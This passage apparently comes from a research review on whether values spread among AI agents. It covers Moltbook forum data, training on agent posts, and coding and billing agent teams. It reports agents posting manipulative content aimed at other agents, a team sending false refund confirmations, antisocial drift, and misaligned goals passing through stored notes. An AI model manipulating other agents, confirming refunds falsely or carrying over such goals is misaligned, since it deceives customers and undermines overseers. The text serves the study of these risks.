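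Moltbook doesn't meet their definition of isolation. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) examined nine days of activity by 27,269 Moltbook agents and found that posting peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were running most of the agents interactively. About one agent in seven showed signs of coordination, such as posting the same text as others.

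The forum also offered few chances for values to spread through conversation. Only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted replied to each other, and 88.8% of comments answered the original post instead of another comment. By a keyword count, posts friendly to humans outnumbered hostile ones by 21 to 1. Hostile and manipulative posts attracted attention, and the four highest-scoring posts on the site all tried to manipulate other agents. But only about 5% of the responses to attacks complied with them, while 7.5% warned against them or reported them and 17% treated them as a philosophical topic.

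The average tone of posts fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours, as thousands of agents joined. This drop alone does not show that individual agents became gloomier, because gloomier newcomers could lower the average without any agent changing.

Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, collected 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days and classified two-thirds of them as neutral in tone and a fifth as positive. They also tested whether agents' writing could harm a model that trains on it. After the heaviest training on Moltbook posts, Qwen2.5-14B's score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. It fell to 21.4% after the same training on an equal amount of Reddit posts, so most of the drop was not specific to agents' writing. Wang and colleagues' truthfulness results lack a control like this.

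### Teams that do worse without changing their values

A group of agents can also behave badly without any agent's values changing. When Srinivasan and colleagues had teams build the sepsis program, all the agents ran on the same model and the coders couldn't message each other, so a bad value had little chance to spread between them. Programs from the Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 teams still caught sepsis less often than a single agent's program, by 36 and 35 percentage points respectively.

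Diffusion of responsibility did more than leave the whole program untested. Coders who noticed a problem could also explain it away or leave it to somebody else. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap with a single agent, and a group chat closed only part of it for the two most capable models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who had the authority to change any part of the program. A change in job descriptions brought the results back to the level of a single agent, which would be odd if the agents had stopped caring about patients.

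An auditor who interviewed each billing agent alone could therefore find nothing wrong, even if the team was sending out false confirmations because each agent assumed that another one checked the bank.

### How the results compare with the theories

Most of the theories make predictions about values that these studies didn't test.

| Theory | What it predicts for a deviant value | What these studies found |
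|---|---|---|
| Concentrated influence | It spreads further from a well-connected agent | Not tested: nobody varied the deviant's position |
| Repeated counting | It gains weight when several agents restate it | Not tested with values, only with factual claims in shared memory |
| Order of observation | It spreads further if its holder speaks first | First speakers swayed GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
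| Premature consensus | Agents who agree on it stop looking for evidence against it | Not tested |
| Bounded confidence | It sways only agents with similar values | Not tested: nobody varied the distance between values |
| Own leanings | Groups on one model move the same way, with or without a deviant | The commonest pattern |
| Filtering | It does less harm if agents discard outlying views | Not tested |

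The explanation with the most support is that agents drift towards the models' own leanings. Groups of identical agents became more utilitarian, and Llama and DeepSeek players became more antisocial without a malicious opponent. On the World Values Survey scales, all three models pushed agents towards traditional and survival values. Most of El and colleagues' political groups drifted to the right, which fits the same pattern.

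However, Llama's antisocial traits rose by another 24.5 points alongside a malicious player, and a leaning the model has regardless of its company can't explain that increase. This is the best evidence so far that one agent's deviation can affect another, but it comes from a model that is weak by the standards of late 2026.

### Telling a changed value from conformity

A change in an agent can outlast a conversation only if something preserves it, such as memory or further training. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that goals can pass to later agents through stored notes.

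The final measurements in the dilemma and game experiments can't distinguish a lasting change from conformity, because the agents still had the whole discussion in their prompts, even when they gave private ratings.

A better test would measure the same agent several times. Suppose a billing agent falsely confirms 2% of refunds before it interacts with other agents. It then works alongside the deviant agent, and the rate is 12% while their conversation is still in its prompt. Researchers would then start a new conversation that contains only what the agent would normally keep, such as its own notes. If the rate returns to 2%, the agent was conforming. If it stays at 12%, the change has outlasted the conversation, and deleting the notes would show whether they are the cause.

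The experiment would need two controls. In one, the agent would work for just as long with a colleague that doesn't have the deviation. If the agent's rate rose to 8% there as well, only 4 of the 10 points in the rise from 2% to 12% would be due to the deviant colleague. In the other, the agent would work alone for the same length of time, since models can drift without contact with other agents. Telling 2% from 12% takes a little over 100 cases per condition, but telling 8% from 12% would take nearly 900.

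The researchers should also give the agent a different kind of case, such as a customer asking about a lost parcel. An agent that has only copied a habit about refunds would probably check where the parcel is. An agent that has come to put closing cases ahead of honesty might say the parcel is on its way.
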